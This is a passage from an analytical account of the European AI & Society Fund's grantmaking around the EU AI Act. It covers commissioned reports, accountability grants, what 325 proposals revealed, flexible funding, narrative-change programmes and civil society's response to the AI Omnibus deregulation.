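It also surveyed nine organisations that had worked on the Act. Only one thought it had the skills for the next stage, while five felt somewhat ready and three did not feel ready. None felt fully ready on funding. All nine felt somewhat ready on coordination, which suggests that the coalition had helped them. The sample is small, though, and all nine could benefit if funders followed the report's advice.

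The second report came out in August 2024, the month the Act came into force. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, went through the guidelines, templates and technical standards that would determine what the law meant in practice. All five worked at ECNL, a coalition member, so they were advising funders to support their own field. But their advice was specific enough for others to check whether funders followed it:

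- pay for coordination, including between groups in Brussels and those in national capitals
- support organisations whose staff win seats on the Act's official advisory bodies
- match groups with technical experts for well-defined tasks
- finance some test cases once the Act applies
- offer emergency money outside the usual grant cycles.

The ECNL team also considered an immediate challenge at the EU's Court of Justice to the national security exemption and the lack of a full ban on remote biometric identification. They thought this was unlikely because it would need a member state's cooperation.

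The Fund's main response was a €4 million programme called Making Regulation Work. The Fund's director, Miller (2024), explained the reasoning in *Making Regulation Work*, where she called the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, a "paper tiger" that companies and governments flagrantly breached. She feared that another unenforced law would reduce confidence in democratic governments and help industry argue against regulation altogether.

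The programme had two open calls. The first offered up to €60,000 for immediate work on the AI Act, and in February 2025 the Fund awarded ten of these grants, worth €400,000 in total. The recipients included groups working on technical standards and others building national networks. The second offered up to €200,000 for projects that used any suitable law to try to hold someone responsible for harm caused by AI. The Fund spent €2 million on 15 projects involving 35 organisations, according to its *Four programmes to shape AI*. Their subjects included workers' rights, environmental damage from data centres and the profiling of Black and migrant communities.

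### What the 325 proposals revealed

The applications for accountability grants gave the Fund a rough survey of the field, which it published in *How ready are social and tech justice organisations*. Social-justice organisations submitted 74% of the proposals and technology groups 26%. In 2021 the Fund was paying organisations such as PICUM and ENAR to take up AI for the first time. Four years later, it no longer had to persuade such groups that AI concerned them.

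Only 44% of the proposals mentioned a legal framework, although the call was for testing and using Europe's rules. Most suggested softer measures, such as new ethics frameworks or raising awareness. The Fund could not tell whether applicants were too unfamiliar with the laws or lacked legal and technical expertise. Timing may partly explain the low share, since applications closed in early January 2025, a month before the Act's first bans took effect. But the GDPR and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already applied and could have supported many projects of the kind the Fund had asked for.

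Applicants were also much more comfortable challenging governments than companies. Most wrote about state uses of AI such as surveillance, and few could explain the wider harm done by generative AI or how to fight it. Only 7% addressed the market dominance of big technology companies, which surprised the Fund because it had recently paid for eight fellowships on that subject. The Fund had also hoped that organisations from different fields would apply together, but many partnerships were between similar groups.

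Civil society's lack of technical expertise is one of the Fund's oldest problems. Its first grantees had asked for contact with computer scientists, and both commissioned reports raised the issue again. In 2026 the Fund was still making the case for more technologists in civil society, in a joint report with Civitates, another pooled fund hosted by NEF. *Bridging the Tech Funding Gap* (Civitates, 2026) recommends that the EU pay for some of this expertise from its next long-term budget and from the fees and fines it collects under the Digital Services Act, which amounts to an admission that foundations can't fill the gap alone.

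### Rapid help and flexible money

The Fund did better at funding unplanned work. In 2025 it created a Collective Action Fund, which gave grantees €10,000 to work together on unexpected problems. Several used it to respond to biometric surveillance at Hungary's Pride marches. When the Commission turned to deregulation, the Fund hired an independent legal academic to identify the provisions most worth defending. Both measures follow ECNL's advice fairly closely, although €10,000 shared between several organisations will not pay for much.

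The European AI & Society Fund published *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026* (2026) with its 2025 annual report. The lessons were to support a diverse community, provide flexible funding, help groups respond quickly, bring grantees and funders together to plan, and build resilience in a hostile climate. The last was the newest. Some public-interest organisations had their offices raided, and many faced surveillance. A record 29 grantees requested the Fund's €5,000 grants for learning and wellbeing, and about one request in five concerned individual wellbeing at work.

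The Fund has repeatedly recommended flexible funding but has not always been able to provide it. From 24 proposals, it selected 14 organisations for renewed grants totalling €1.8 million for 2026 and 2027, and ended its support for the other ten. Only eight of the 14 were eligible for unrestricted funding, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*.

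Some of the grants also shrank. EDRi received €160,000 in the 2024 renewals, for about 18 months, and €120,000 in the new round, for two years. That cuts its yearly support from roughly €107,000 to €60,000, leaving aside any other grants from the Fund. EDRi still coordinates the coalition on AI and now also has to monitor enforcement.

This may be partly because the Fund now divides its money between general support and more targeted programmes. The European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* promises both, with targeted grants possible in climate, labour and what it calls "our social fabric". The strategy's three objectives are a stronger public-interest community, more money for the field, and closer planning between funders and civil society. The Network of European Foundations reported in 2026 that the Fund's first two priorities were helping groups that work on accountability adapt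 to the new politics and countering the technology industry's influence over how people talk about AI.

### Changing how people talk about AI

The second priority stems from the weak communications the Fund noticed in 2023. Grantees had since told the Fund that widespread beliefs, such as that regulation stifles innovation, were among the biggest obstacles they faced. A law passed against public opinion may not last, and the Omnibus gave them a recent example.

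With Luminate and the Future Narratives Lab, the Fund used interviews, roundtables and a survey to study whether European groups could change those beliefs. The Fund's report, *Shaping the AI debate*, found plenty of enthusiasm but few staff with the right skills. Participants also admitted that they had concentrated on AI's harms for so long that they had no positive vision of AI to offer, which they thought encouraged fatalism.

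In July 2026 the Fund opened a €2 million programme to test new messages on data centres, jobs and young people, with grants of up to €150,000. According to its *Call for proposals* (2026), the Fund chose these themes because research suggested that the public already cared about them. The data-centre theme also addresses a gap from 2023, when very few applicants proposed work on climate and technology. The Fund is due to announce its decisions on 14 December 2026.

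The terms of these grants don't fit well with the research behind them. Participants had said that short-term funding, which demands quick and measurable results, pulled them away from the slow work of changing beliefs. The new grants start in February 2027 and all activities must end by September 2028. That is 20 months, only slightly longer than the 18-month grants the Fund found too short for the AI Act, and the Fund warns recipients not to rely on a renewal. The short term is partly reasonable, because the programme is an experiment and the Fund wants to learn which approaches work before paying for more.

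### Defending the Act a second time

The Omnibus brought back the problem of reactive work on a much larger scale. Civil-society groups had to analyse 300 pages of technical proposals and lobby against them while still working on the implementation of the existing Act. In *Standing up for safeguards* (2026), a briefing for other foundations, the Fund said groups were having to "refight old battles". It also saw a longer-term problem, because groups busy saving old protections had little time to propose anything new.

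The Fund used the briefing partly to appeal for money and invite foundations to join. It conceded that EU technology rules are complex and overlapping, and that companies have a legitimate complaint about this, but argued that the Commission's proposals failed to solve the problem and weakened protection for the public.

Much of its advice to funders would have been familiar to the grantees of 2023: flexible and predictable money, support for coordination, and help with long-term strategy and public narratives. The advice to fund national as well as European work was based on more experience. The Fund said that its own and other funders' grants had noticeably strengthened coalitions in six countries, including Germany, Italy and Spain. In Italy, for example, it had supported The Good Lobby in setting up a digital rights network.

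In March 2026 the Fund expected Parliament to keep public registration, with looser conditions, for systems that providers themselves exempt. This is roughly what happened. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) welcomed the rejection of "some of the most dangerous changes" but still saw the outcome as a loss for fundamental rights.

The delay to the high-risk duties has also disrupted the timing of the Fund's grants. Under the original schedule, the 14 organisations with renewed grants would have had more than a year to monitor those duties. For uses such as hiring and education, the duties now start in December 2027, the same month the two-year renewals end.
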